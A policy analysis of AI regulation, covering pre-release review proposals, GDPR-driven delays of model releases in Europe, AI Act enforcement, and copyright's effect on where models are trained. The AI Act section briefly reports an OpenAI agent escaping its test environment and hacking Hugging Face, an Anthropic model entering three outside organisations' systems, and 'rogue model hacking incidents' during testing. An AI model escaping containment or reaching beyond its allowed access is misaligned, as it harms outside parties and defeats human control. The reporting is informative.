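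They accept that countries with cheaper requirements might attract laboratories and computing infrastructure, but point out that drug regulation did not become a race to the bottom. European countries long accepted weaker evidence than the United States did, then moved towards the American standard, and many observers now think European drug regulation is stricter. This is encouraging, but European governments had their own patients to protect, whereas a country hosting an AI developer may bear only a small part of the risk it creates.

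A model can also do harm before its release. A drug that fails in trials goes unused and few people would want to steal it, but a thief who copies a model can use it at once. In 2026 developers disclosed what the Center for American Progress calls "rogue model hacking incidents", some of which happened during their own tests. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval earlier, for large training runs or data centres.

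Strict rules may also achieve less in practice than they require. Carpenter and Ezell cite a finding that companies promised 85 further studies of drugs the FDA approved in 2008 but had completed only 26 five years later. If AI developers were equally slow to meet a regulator's requirements, r′ would stay closer to r and a rule would backfire at a lower leakage rate.

### The argument over an "FDA for AI"

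Altman asked Congress in 2023 for an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability. Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, raised a similar idea in May 2026. He said the government might let companies release risky models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026).

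*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a reply to Hassett, argues against FDA-style approval for AI. The FDA approved the heart drug propranolol, a beta blocker, three years after Europeans could get it, and took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure and angina. The essay cites estimates that the delays to propranolol and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. Officials are blamed when an approved drug hurts someone, but rarely when patients die waiting for one, a group the essay calls the "invisible graveyard". Because AI models have uses throughout the economy, the essay argues that delaying one could do even more harm than delaying a medicine. It also argues that requiring approval would favour large companies and might violate the constitutional protection of free speech. It proposes voluntary testing instead, along with early access for people who defend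 computer networks.

The unseen harm from delay is a serious objection, but it is much harder to measure for AI than for drugs. Economists could estimate how many people died for lack of beta blockers because trials measured how many deaths the drugs prevent. Even then the estimates could mislead, as the injuries from practolol, another beta blocker, showed. Nobody has a comparable figure for a month without a new AI model. AI Now Institute sees this lack of evidence as an argument for something like approval, because the FDA made companies investigate whether their drugs worked as well as whether they were safe. It thinks FDA-style review suits particular applications, such as medical tools, better than the general models behind them, whose possible harms nobody can list in advance.

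The critics are right that the speed of AI matters. Drugs take 10 to 15 years to develop, while models often last only 10 to 15 months, by the essay's estimate. A 90-day review would take up nearly a third of a ten-month model's life, and a 30-day review about a tenth. If a 30-day review delayed every developer's models equally, customers would always get new models about a month later than they otherwise would. If only one developer faced the review, it would lose a tenth of its selling time to rivals, which would make displacement much more likely.

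Fear of falling behind affected the American rule before there was any evidence that development was moving abroad. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Trump postponed the first version of an executive order because he worried it would weaken the country's advantage in AI. The version he signed on 2 June cut the proposed review from 90 days to 30 (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, but they do not need a licence.

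Ten days later, the export controls on Anthropic's models made participation look much less voluntary. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result involuntary licensing and objects that even the administration doesn't know what a company must do to pass. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's departing AI adviser, still said in July that there would be no formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

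Unpublished requirements may favour large companies even more than published ones would. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House largely left out open-source developers when it gave companies a preview of its testing framework. Drug regulation gives some reason for concern, since small companies lost ground after 1962. But a shift of business from small developers to OpenAI or Google is leakage only if the larger companies are less careful.

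Some supporters of regulation want Congress to replace the informal system. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) calls for a new expert agency. The Center for American Progress would let the president temporarily restrict a model, as long as the government disclosed its decision and the developer could challenge it in court.

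## AI models released late or not at all in the EU and the UK

American AI companies have released some models in Europe months after their American launch and have kept others out altogether. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the research organisation the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 releases of large language models, the type of model behind ChatGPT. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made these releases from June 2018 to May 2026. Of the 375, 11 percent reached the EU later than the United States or not at all. For the UK, the figure was 7 percent.

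Those shares correspond to about 41 releases in the EU and 26 in the UK. GovAI counts 68 cases, so a release that was late in both places apparently counts as two. A model that came a few weeks late also counts the same as one that never came, so the shares don't measure how long the delays were.

Of the four companies, Meta delayed or withheld the largest share of its releases in both places, about 26 percent in the EU and 15 percent in the UK. If Meta accounted for a quarter of the 375 releases, for example, the EU rate for the other three companies would be about 6 percent.

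The delays rarely affected the most capable model available at the time. GovAI identified that model using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. The UK never had to wait for the model at the top of the index. The EU waited once, for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which Americans could use on Anthropic's website from 4 March 2024 and people in the EU only from 14 May, 71 days later. European developers could still build Opus into their own software from the first day, through Anthropic's API. The index measures only what a model can do, though, and some users may miss a voice or image feature more than a few points of capability.

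Delays also became rarer over time, and GovAI found none among the models that companies released to the public in the first five months of 2026. That period is short, so the absence of delays could be due to chance. If the companies released 20 models in it, and each still had an 11 percent chance of reaching the EU late, the chance of seeing no delays would be about one in ten. GovAI suggests that the longer decline happened because companies had built up their legal departments and had more reason to sell everywhere, and because regulators had clarified how data protection law applies to language models. It adds that American national security policy, including the export controls on Anthropic's models, may now be a greater obstacle for Europeans than regulation.

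### What caused the delays

GovAI attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that was not ready. The remaining three have neither explanation. These attributions are tentative, and the main cause may not be the only one. If they are right, regulation was the main cause of at least 29 late or missing releases in the EU, or 8 percent of all releases. This minimum assumes that all 12 cases not attributed mainly to regulation happened in the EU.

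GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model. Most of the regulatory cases involved an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the report, told Markeviciute in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that European regulation, "primarily the GDPR", had sometimes led companies to delay or withhold models. News coverage often attributes delays to the AI Act instead. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* lists several examples, including Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, which arrived nine months later than in the United States and then only in eight member states. An EU-wide law cannot by itself explain why those eight countries had the feature and the other 19 did not.

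The GDPR allows a company to use personal data only on one of a few legal grounds. Arnal (2025), in *AI at Risk in the EU*, explains that two of them matter for training AI: consent and legitimate interest. Consent requires people to actively agree before the company uses their data. Legitimate interest lets the company use the data without asking if its reasons outweigh the rights of the people concerned, but the company must be able to justify that judgment to the regulator. Language models learn from enormous quantities of text, much of which mentions identifiable people, so asking each of them is impractical. Developers therefore usually have to rely on legitimate interest, and for years nobody knew how far European regulators would accept it.

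The delays fit the explanation that products arrive later when they raise more data protection problems. Features that handle images, sound or live video faced greater barriers than text, and photographs and voices identify people more directly than most writing does. Meta, which wanted to train on its own users' posts, had the most delays. Voice features may also arrive later because they need more work on languages.

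A comparison over time is less useful. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, so only the last ten months of GovAI's data could show their effect, and the Commission could not yet enforce them in those months. The GDPR took effect a month before the data begin, so the data include no earlier period for comparison. The case that the GDPR caused the delays therefore depends mostly on the reasons for individual decisions, which GovAI had to find in public sources. A company often knows best why it held a model back, but it may prefer to blame a law it dislikes.

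One such dispute involves Apple, which GovAI did not study. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), Apple announced that its new assistant would not come to European iPhones and iPads with that year's software. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a law meant to stop the largest platforms from shutting out competitors, and said regulators had rejected all its proposals for supporting rival assistants safely. According to Newsday, a European Commission spokesman replied that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", because nothing in the law prohibits new products.

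The best evidence for Apple's claim that the law caused the delay is that it planned to offer the same assistant to Europeans on Macs, where the law's duties for operating systems do not apply. Translation problems or a lack of computing power would have delayed the Mac version too. But the Commission is also right that Apple had a choice, since it could have launched on iPhones by giving rivals the access regulators wanted. The rule and Apple's refusal were both necessary for the delay, so a researcher could reasonably attribute it to either.

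In June 2023 Google told the Irish Data Protection Commission, its main supervisor in the EU, that it would launch its chatbot Bard in the EU that week. A deputy commissioner said publicly that the regulator had not seen a detailed briefing or an assessment of the risks to personal data, and that the launch would not go ahead that week. Google launched Bard in the EU in July. The regulator confirmed that Google had first made changes, including more transparency and new controls for users, according to Akin Gump's *Google announced it would roll out its AI chatbot, Bard* (2023). Americans had been able to use Bard since March, so the full delay was nearly four months, but the regulator's intervention directly explains only the last month. During the earlier months Google may have been preparing for European law, adding languages, or both.

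### The UK as a partial control

The UK kept the GDPR in nearly the same form when it left the EU, but it has a single national regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. The UK is not subject to the AI Act or the Digital Markets Act. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes the UK as less cautious than the EU in its AI policy but more willing than the US to address risks.

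| Product | United States | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard | March 2023 | March 2023 | July 2023 |
| Claude 3 Opus on the web | March 2024 | March 2024 | May 2024 |
| Meta's assistant, Meta AI | September 2023 | October 2024 | March 2025 |
| OpenAI's video tool, Sora | December 2024 | February 2025 | February 2025 |

Over the whole period GovAI studied, the EU had about 15 more late or missing releases than the UK. GovAI attributes this difference to the EU's more aggressive enforcement of data protection law and its slower clarification of how that law applies to language models. The difference leaves out part of the law's effect, because the UK has the law too, and it presumably caused some of the UK's own 26 late or missing releases.

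Language could explain part of the gap, since a product in English is ready for Britain before it is ready for Poland. But it cannot be the main reason in the first two rows of the table, because Ireland is also English-speaking and had to wait for Bard and the Claude app along with the rest of the EU.

Sora shows a different weakness in the comparison. Fortune (2025) blamed its absence on the regulatory frameworks of both the EU and the UK. But OpenAI launched it in both at the same time, which suggests the company planned one release for the whole region. If so, EU law may have delayed Sora in Britain too, and the comparison would understate the effect of the EU's rules. The same echo effect made Britain an imperfect control for American drug law.

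### Italy's block of ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models, did not check users' ages, and had recently leaked some users' data. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. It restored access on 28 April, after publishing more information about how it used data, giving Europeans a form to object to the use of their data for training, and adding an age check for Italians.

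The block was sudden and affected only one EU country, so the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky could compare changes in Italy with changes over the same days in European countries that kept ChatGPT. Their paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), uses the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Italians also searched more for tools that get around internet blocks, and more of them used Tor, a network that hides where a user is.

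The two economists' later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covers more than 36,000 programmers and also measures the quality of their work. Without ChatGPT, less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The block's effect was therefore more varied than a month of halved output for Italian programmers. It seems to have briefly disrupted some people's work, with effects that depended on what they used ChatGPT for.

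The rise in circumvention is easier to interpret. Many people can reach a blocked website through a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country, and Fortune describes Europeans doing this to use other AI tools unavailable where they live. This is a small form of leakage among users, because some of the use that the Garante had stopped continued without Italian protections. But these Italians were still using ChatGPT rather than a less careful developer's product, and OpenAI did not have to move any work.

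In December 2024 the Garante also fined OpenAI €15 million, and the company said it would appeal. OpenAI had changed its service long before then, because losing access to the Italian market was a more immediate problem than a fine it could challenge.

### Meta's pause on training with Europeans' posts

In May 2024 Meta told its European users that it would train its Llama models on what they had posted on Facebook and Instagram since 2007, apart from private chats. Its legal basis was legitimate interest rather than consent, so users who disagreed had to object. Noyb, a privacy group led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, complained to 11 national authorities on 6 June, arguing that Meta had no legitimate interest and was putting the burden on users. On 14 June Meta paused the plan in the EU at the Irish regulator's request. It also paused the plan in the UK.

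Meta had now stopped the project in both the EU and the UK, which had nearly the same law. Three months later, on 13 September, it announced that it would go ahead in the UK. The British regulator had not formally approved the plan, but it welcomed Meta's changes, which included a simpler way to object and more time to do so.

The EU took much longer. Arnal counts up to 46 authorities that could interpret the GDPR differently: one in each of the 27 member states, 16 in the German states, and those of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The Irish regulator asked for an opinion from the European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities coordinate, and the Board published it on 17 December 2024. The opinion set out a three-step test: identify the company's interest, ask whether the processing is necessary for it, and weigh that interest against people's rights. The Board left each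 national authority to apply the test to particular models, so Meta still had no definite answer.

Meta announced in April 2025 that it would resume its plans to train in the EU. Slaughter and May reported that a German consumer association, supported by noyb, had warned the company about these plans. The association then asked a court in Cologne for an injunction, which the court refused on 23 May. Meta started training four days later. It had waited eleven and a half months in the EU, compared with three in the UK, and most of the difference came from how the EU applies its law. Arnal argues more generally that the GDPR's implementation holds back technology more than its text does.

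Arnal is less convincing in treating the faster answer as plainly better. British users also had less time to decide whether they wanted Meta to use 17 years of their posts, and a company cannot easily remove a person's data from a model it has already trained. By the time Meta resumed in the EU, it had given users longer notice and an easier objection form. These are benefits of the delay, although nobody has tried to value them.

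Meta also blamed the pause for the late arrival of its assistant, Meta AI. In June 2024 it claimed that it could not launch the assistant in Europe because, without local data, the product would be second-rate. But Meta launched the assistant in the EU in March 2025, two months before it began training on European posts, and said it had not used EU users' data for the model behind it. Meta was therefore able to launch without the posts. It may have changed its mind about the quality it needed, or it may have been using the delay to put pressure on regulators.

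In July 2024 Meta went further and announced that it would withhold its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. It still planned to offer them in the UK. Because anyone could download the models, Meta enforced the decision through its licence, which denied permission to people and companies based in the EU. European customers could still use finished products that contained the models. TechRepublic reports that Meta again left out Europe when it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

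### Apps that nobody launched

GovAI counts models available in the United States and checks whether they reached Europe. Like the comparisons of American and British drugs, this method misses any product that a company decided not to develop. Peltzman had tried to estimate how many drugs were missing for this reason, and Janssen, Kesler and two other economists made a similar estimate for the GDPR in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and in the following quarters developers launched half as many new ones as before.

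The economists argue that losing these apps hurt consumers, even though most apps have few users, because developers cannot predict which apps will succeed. Suppose one new app in a hundred becomes popular. If developers can't tell which one it will be, halving the number of launches also halves the number of popular apps. If they could tell, the GDPR would make them drop only the other 99, and consumers would lose almost nothing. The economists combined a model of what users want with a model of when developers find a launch worthwhile, and compared the long-run market with and without the GDPR. They estimated that the law reduced both app use and consumer surplus by about a third.

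The estimate shares some of the weaknesses of Peltzman's. The GDPR applies to any app offered to people in the EU, wherever the developer is, so there was no comparable group of unaffected apps. Google also raised its technical requirements for new apps in August 2018, which may explain some of the later fall. The consumer surplus also excludes the value of better privacy, just as Peltzman's first calculation excluded the value of safer drugs.

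The result is also hard to apply to frontier models. Individuals and small companies make many apps, and a few thousand euros in legal costs can decide whether a launch is worthwhile for them. Meta or Google can afford the lawyers and will build a new model for the American market anyway. The study is more relevant to small European companies that might have built products on top of frontier models. If data protection law discouraged them from starting, neither the app study, which ends in 2019, nor GovAI's count of releases would show it.

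### Whether any of the work moved

Late release is not evidence that AI development moved. GovAI recorded when customers got access to a model, which does not show where the company trained it. All four companies in GovAI's study had their headquarters in the United States before the delays and kept them there.

Of these cases, Meta's pause comes closest to affecting development, because it concerned training itself. The pause removed European posts from the training data, but Meta went on training Llama models without them, so the rule did not send a project out of Europe.

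Displacement is more plausible, because a company that consults the regulator first can lose users to one that launches and deals with the objections later. Google had to satisfy the Irish regulator before it could launch Bard in the EU. OpenAI had not restricted access to ChatGPT, so Europeans could use it while Bard was delayed, except during the Italian block. Meta paused its training when the regulator asked it to, but the Irish authority was still investigating in April 2025 how X had used Europeans' public posts to train its Grok models. In these cases "less careful" would mean less careful with personal data, not with dangerous capabilities.

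The Llama licence may have had a similar effect. A European company that wanted to download a model for images could use one from the Chinese developer Alibaba. That would be displacement only if the company chose Alibaba's model because of the licence and Alibaba took less care than Meta. Data protection law can also restrict foreign rivals. Arnal reports that the Garante banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and that the French and Spanish authorities opened investigations.

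### Since enforcement of the AI Act began

The GovAI researchers warn that enforcement of the AI Act could still create barriers (Figueiredo, 2026, *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*). Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

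The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, describes the office as very cooperative until then. Providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable ones, had to answer additional questions. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents.

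Those incidents included an OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model that got into the systems of three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, adds that the two companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. One difficulty may be that the Act exempts most testing before a model reaches the market.

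If the Act now delays releases, models with systemic risk should be the first to arrive late, because their providers have the most duties. The launches since August do not yet show this. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to businesses and security partners first, so most of its paying subscribers had to wait, both in Europe and elsewhere. The AI Downside's *OpenAI Launched GPT-6 Astra to Headlines, Not to Paying Users* (2026) concluded that the model had not reached Europe at all, because OpenAI offered no option to keep customers' data on European servers. The missing option does not support that conclusion, because although a bank or hospital may need it, other Europeans can use a model without it.

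Meta released Muse Wonder, its most capable model, in October. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) raises one European issue, which is how much documentation Meta must give the AI Office. Meta would owe less if it made the model freely available to download, and it had not decided whether to do so. Two or three launches in four months are too few to establish that the Act has had no effect, especially as the AI Office has only begun to use its powers.

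Some European delays in 2026 were not caused by European law. In June, OpenAI confined the first, limited release of a new model to the United States, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 three months after the company's selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

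Companies can also sell a model without meeting every requirement instead of delaying it. The AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of a model's training data, partly so that copyright holders can enforce their rights. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found 39 such summaries in the first week of enforcement and concluded that another 20 models should have had one.

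## Copyright law and the choice of where to train models

European data protection law protects people in Europe wherever a company processes their data, so Meta could not have escaped it by training on European posts in Texas. Copyright is easier to escape because each country's law covers copying within its borders. Developers do most of their copying when they train a model, as they download text, images or music, clean the files, store them in a data centre and run them through the model. The finished model is a file of numbers that a company can offer almost anywhere over the internet. A developer that wants to avoid British copyright law can keep its researchers in London, rent a data centre in another country to make the copies there, and sell the result in Britain.

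This makes copyright the constraint most likely to move training abroad. Because copyright isn't a safety rule, training a model abroad to avoid a copyright claim doesn't in itself make the model more dangerous. But when training leaves a country for any reason, that country loses the chance to supervise the model before its release.

### The law in five places

Text and data mining is computer analysis that looks for patterns in large amounts of material. OpenAI's *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) cites two countries with broad copyright exceptions for it. Japan's 2019 exception covers uses in which nobody enjoys the thoughts or sentiments that a work expresses, and these normally include AI training. Singapore allows copying for computer analysis if the person copying has lawful access to the work and uses the copy for nothing else.

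The EU's 2019 copyright directive also lets companies mine works they can lawfully access, unless the owners opt out by reserving their rights. The EU's Court of Justice has yet to decide whether this exception covers training language models. In November 2026 one of its Advocates General, Maciej Szpunar, advised the court in a case that the Hungarian publisher Like Company had brought against Google. He thinks the exception usually covers training, as long as developers avoid obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*. The court often follows such advice, but it may not rule on whether training is covered. In the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he calls the training questions hypothetical because nothing shows that Google trained its models on the publisher's articles.

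Britain's copyright exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial use, so a company training a commercial model there generally needs permission from copyright owners (DLA Piper, 2026). In December 2024 the government proposed a commercial exception that copyright owners could opt out of. When it replied to Edward Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights* in August 2026, it was still reviewing how much control creators should have.

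| | May a company copy works to train a commercial model? | Can owners refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes, if the purpose is not to enjoy the works | No general opt-out |
| Singapore | Yes, with lawful access | No general opt-out |
| EU | Probably, with lawful access | Yes, by opting out |
| UK | Only with permission | Yes |
| United States | Only if the copying is fair use | Only if it is not |

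If nothing but copyright mattered, a developer would choose Japan or Singapore and avoid Britain.

### American rulings and settlements

American copyright law has no specific exception for AI training. Developers rely on fair use, a general defence for which a court weighs the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. In February 2025 a federal judge in Delaware rejected this defence from Ross Intelligence, which had used a competitor's material to train a legal search tool. Four months later, two judges in California accepted it for training language models, in *Bartz v Anthropic* and *Kadrey v Meta*, largely because the models did not reproduce the books for users, according to JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA-protected music*. The authors suing Meta had also failed to show that its training harmed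 the market for their books.

The judge in Anthropic's case held that training on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated ones was not. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company had stored more than seven million pirated books and settled for $1.5 billion. Losing at trial could have cost far more, because American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work. The ruling suggests that a developer can greatly reduce its legal risk by buying its books, without moving its training to another country.

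Other judges may disagree. The legality of training was still unsettled in November 2026, according to *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026). Copyright owners and others filed eight new AI copyright lawsuits that month, according to *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026).

### OpenAI's argument and the reply of rights holders

The British consultation offered four options: leave the law unchanged, require licences in all cases, create a broad exception, or create one with an opt-out. The government preferred the opt-out. In its February 2025 submission, OpenAI asked for the broad exception instead, subject to conditions such as using only lawfully obtained copies.

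OpenAI argued that investment in AI infrastructure will go to countries whose rules encourage AI development, and that researchers will gather where companies train their models. As an example, it cited the Stargate Project, its newly announced plan to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure, which it said was possible because fair use and other exceptions protect AI development. It also warned that an opt-out would force developers to check for newly reserved works before each training run, which could leave Britain with less capable models. This second effect would be a lag rather than a relocation of development.

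Rights holders considered even the government's opt-out deeply unfair, according to ITPro's *OpenAI woos UK government amid consultation on AI training and copyright*. News organisations, book publishers and the music industry campaigned against it under the slogan "Make it Fair". They want developers to ask for permission and pay. Some have begun to offer licences on a large scale. In July 2026 the German music collecting society GEMA launched a licensed dataset of about 178,000 sound files, according to Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026). OpenAI objects that compulsory licensing would favour the largest technology companies, which can afford more licences and already own a lot of data.

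In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta funded, Biga (2026) agrees with OpenAI that countries with restrictive data-mining rules lose AI development, but he wants less than OpenAI does. He considers the European opt-out a balanced compromise if the law makes clear what counts as a valid reservation of rights.

OpenAI's conduct does not support its claim that companies need legal certainty before they invest billions. It announced Stargate in January 2025, five months before the first American rulings on whether training a language model is fair use, though it may have expected to win. OpenAI also opened its first foreign office in London in 2023, when British law had no exception for commercial text and data mining. It says it went there partly to hire British researchers, which weakens the link between where companies hire researchers and where the law lets them train models.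 However, OpenAI's London research staff was still small in 2025, and it might have been larger under a different law.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company, over the image generator Stable Diffusion, alleging that the company had copied Getty's photographs to train the model. That copying could infringe British copyright only if it had happened in Britain. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* reports that Getty eventually accepted there was no evidence of this and withdrew the claim, along with one about the images the model produced. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that the judge later had the court's order state that she had not ruled on the training claim.

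Getty's remaining argument was about importing. British law forbids a company to import or distribute an article that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an infringing copy. An article made abroad can count as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. According to Slaughter and May's *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), Getty argued that people had imported Stable Diffusion by downloading it in Britain. It did not claim that the model contained its photographs, but argued that the law does not require an imported article to contain a copy.

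In November 2025 the High Court accepted half of this argument, holding that something intangible, such as a model, can be an article (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). But the judge held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because it did not store or reproduce Getty's works and never had. On this reading, a company can copy photographs abroad without permission and bring the resulting model into Britain, as long as the model contains no copies.

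The judge let Getty appeal because the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (quoted in Tobitt, Press Gazette, 2025). Getty took its argument to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. If it wins, training abroad will no longer protect a developer whose model people download in Britain. A developer might still keep its model on American servers and let British customers use it over the internet, which may not count as importing anything. The appeal cannot settle whether training in Britain is lawful, because the High Court never decided that.

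The case shows why a developer might want to train outside Britain, but not that Stability AI did so because of copyright or would otherwise have trained its model in Britain.

### European claims against training abroad

The EU tries to remove this advantage through the AI Act's copyright duties, which Recital 106 extends to models trained abroad. Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in Europe must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including owners' opt-outs. A developer that trains in the United States and sells in Germany would have to respect a French publisher's opt-out even if American law allowed the copying.

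It is uncertain how far this reaches. Recitals, which form a law's explanatory introduction, help courts interpret it but cannot create duties by themselves. Copyright law also normally applies only within the jurisdiction that enacted it. Szpunar discusses whether EU copyright can protect works against training outside the Union, but this is part of the question he advises the court to leave undecided. The European Commission enforces the AI Act, and a fine paid to the Commission does not compensate a publisher.

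On 31 July 2026, the Munich Regional Court went further, ruling largely for GEMA in its lawsuit against Suno, an American company whose model generates music. Bristows describes the judgment as the first in Europe to find a company liable for training that took place entirely outside the EU. GEMA had sued over songs including "Rasputin" and "Forever Young", which Suno accepted were in its training data. Suno had got around YouTube's technical protection to save the streamed songs as permanent files, a practice called stream-ripping.

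The judges applied American law to the copying done in the United States to train Suno's model, and held that it was not fair use. They distinguished the cases against Anthropic and Meta because simple prompts made Suno's model produce music very similar to the original songs, and because they thought Suno's service competed with those songs. They applied German law to the model's use in Germany, and found that the model had memorised the songs, so storing it on German servers was another act of copying, which the mining exception did not cover. They also held Suno, rather than its users, responsible for the music the model generated. Complying with the AI Act would not have been a defence.

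A German court ordered Suno to stop copying the songs in the case for training, even in the United States. The court would have trouble enforcing that order against an American company with no presence in Germany, but it also prohibited Suno from offering the model in Germany, which is easier to enforce. The judgment is not final. The special rule that gave the court jurisdiction over the American training is available only to collecting societies such as GEMA, not to ordinary publishers or record labels.

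Because the court applied American law to American training, by the same reasoning it would apply Japanese law to training in Japan, where the copying might be lawful, so a developer could still benefit from moving there. Moving would not help with a model that memorises songs, because German law applies to the copy stored in Germany wherever the company made it. GEMA's general counsel evidently thinks the ruling leaves companies a reason to move. In GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*, he asks European lawmakers to help prevent AI companies from relocating to countries that do not respect copyright.

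The Munich and London courts judged different models on different evidence, so their rulings on whether a model contains copies of its training data do not necessarily conflict. In Munich, GEMA could show outputs that closely matched its songs. Instead of moving training elsewhere, developers can respond to the Munich ruling by preventing their models from memorising works.

### Whether copyright has moved any training

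Onward's *Permission to Learn*, a British think tank report, points out that none of the most prominent language models are trained in the UK. But OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies and would probably train their models mainly in the United States under any British law. Stability AI is a more plausible example of relocation because it is based in London and says it trains its models entirely outside the UK. Its decision would still be evidence of leakage only if there were some sign that it would have trained them in Britain under a more permissive law.

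Japan and Singapore are a better test, because they relaxed their laws while American law remained uncertain. If copyright largely decided where companies train, both countries should have gained frontier training. OpenAI would have had good reason to mention this gain when it told the British government that investment follows permissive law. Instead, it cited Japan to argue that music and animation kept growing after the 2019 exception, and cited the United States as an example of where investment goes. The leading developers also remain based mainly in the United States and China, but this is only indirect evidence, since an American company can train a model in Japan without moving its headquarters.

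Power, chips and capital explain where frontier models are trained at least as well as copyright does. A large training run needs many thousands of advanced chips, enough electricity to run them, and investors who can pay for both. The United States has more of the capital and influences which countries can buy the chips. British industrial electricity is among the most expensive in the developed world, which would discourage large training runs there even if Britain copied Japan's copyright law.

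These other causes also make Singapore a weaker test of copyright's influence than it appears. Its copyright exception took effect in 2021, but the government stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because they used so much land and power. Singapore was unlikely to attract a very large training cluster in those years. A lack of new training there would show that a permissive law is not enough to attract it, but not that copyright is irrelevant when a company chooses between sites with similar costs.

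Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, the largest payment in these cases, equals 0.3 percent of the planned Stargate investment. A court order against using a model could cost a developer much more. But if the main risk is a settlement of this size, a small difference in the cost of chips and electricity should matter more than copyright to a developer choosing where to train.

Copyright probably matters more for companies that build image and music models. These models usually need less computing power than frontier language models, so they can be trained in more places, and much of the material the companies want belongs to other companies that are ready to sue. Stability AI and Suno both fit this description, so neither case is good evidence about where a company would train the largest and potentially most dangerous models.

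If training did move because of copyright, authors might gain nothing. Suppose British law drives ten training runs abroad, and the developers copy the same books there without paying. The leakage rate is then 100 percent, and the authors lose as much as before. Britain also loses the investment and any chance to inspect the training. A rule that applies when a company sells the model, such as the AI Act's, could avoid this result if the Commission can enforce it.

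### Data that careful developers avoid

A developer can also gain an advantage by ignoring copyright at home. Suno trained on music it had taken without permission, built a product, and then settled with Warner Music and reached a licensing deal in November 2025. A competitor that waited for licences would have had less music to train on and would probably have launched later. Anthropic likewise used its pirated library before it paid for the infringement. At a Senate hearing in 2025, the attorney Maxwell Pritt accused Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic of the "largest domestic piracy of intellectual property in our nation's history", which the companies dispute by claiming fair use.

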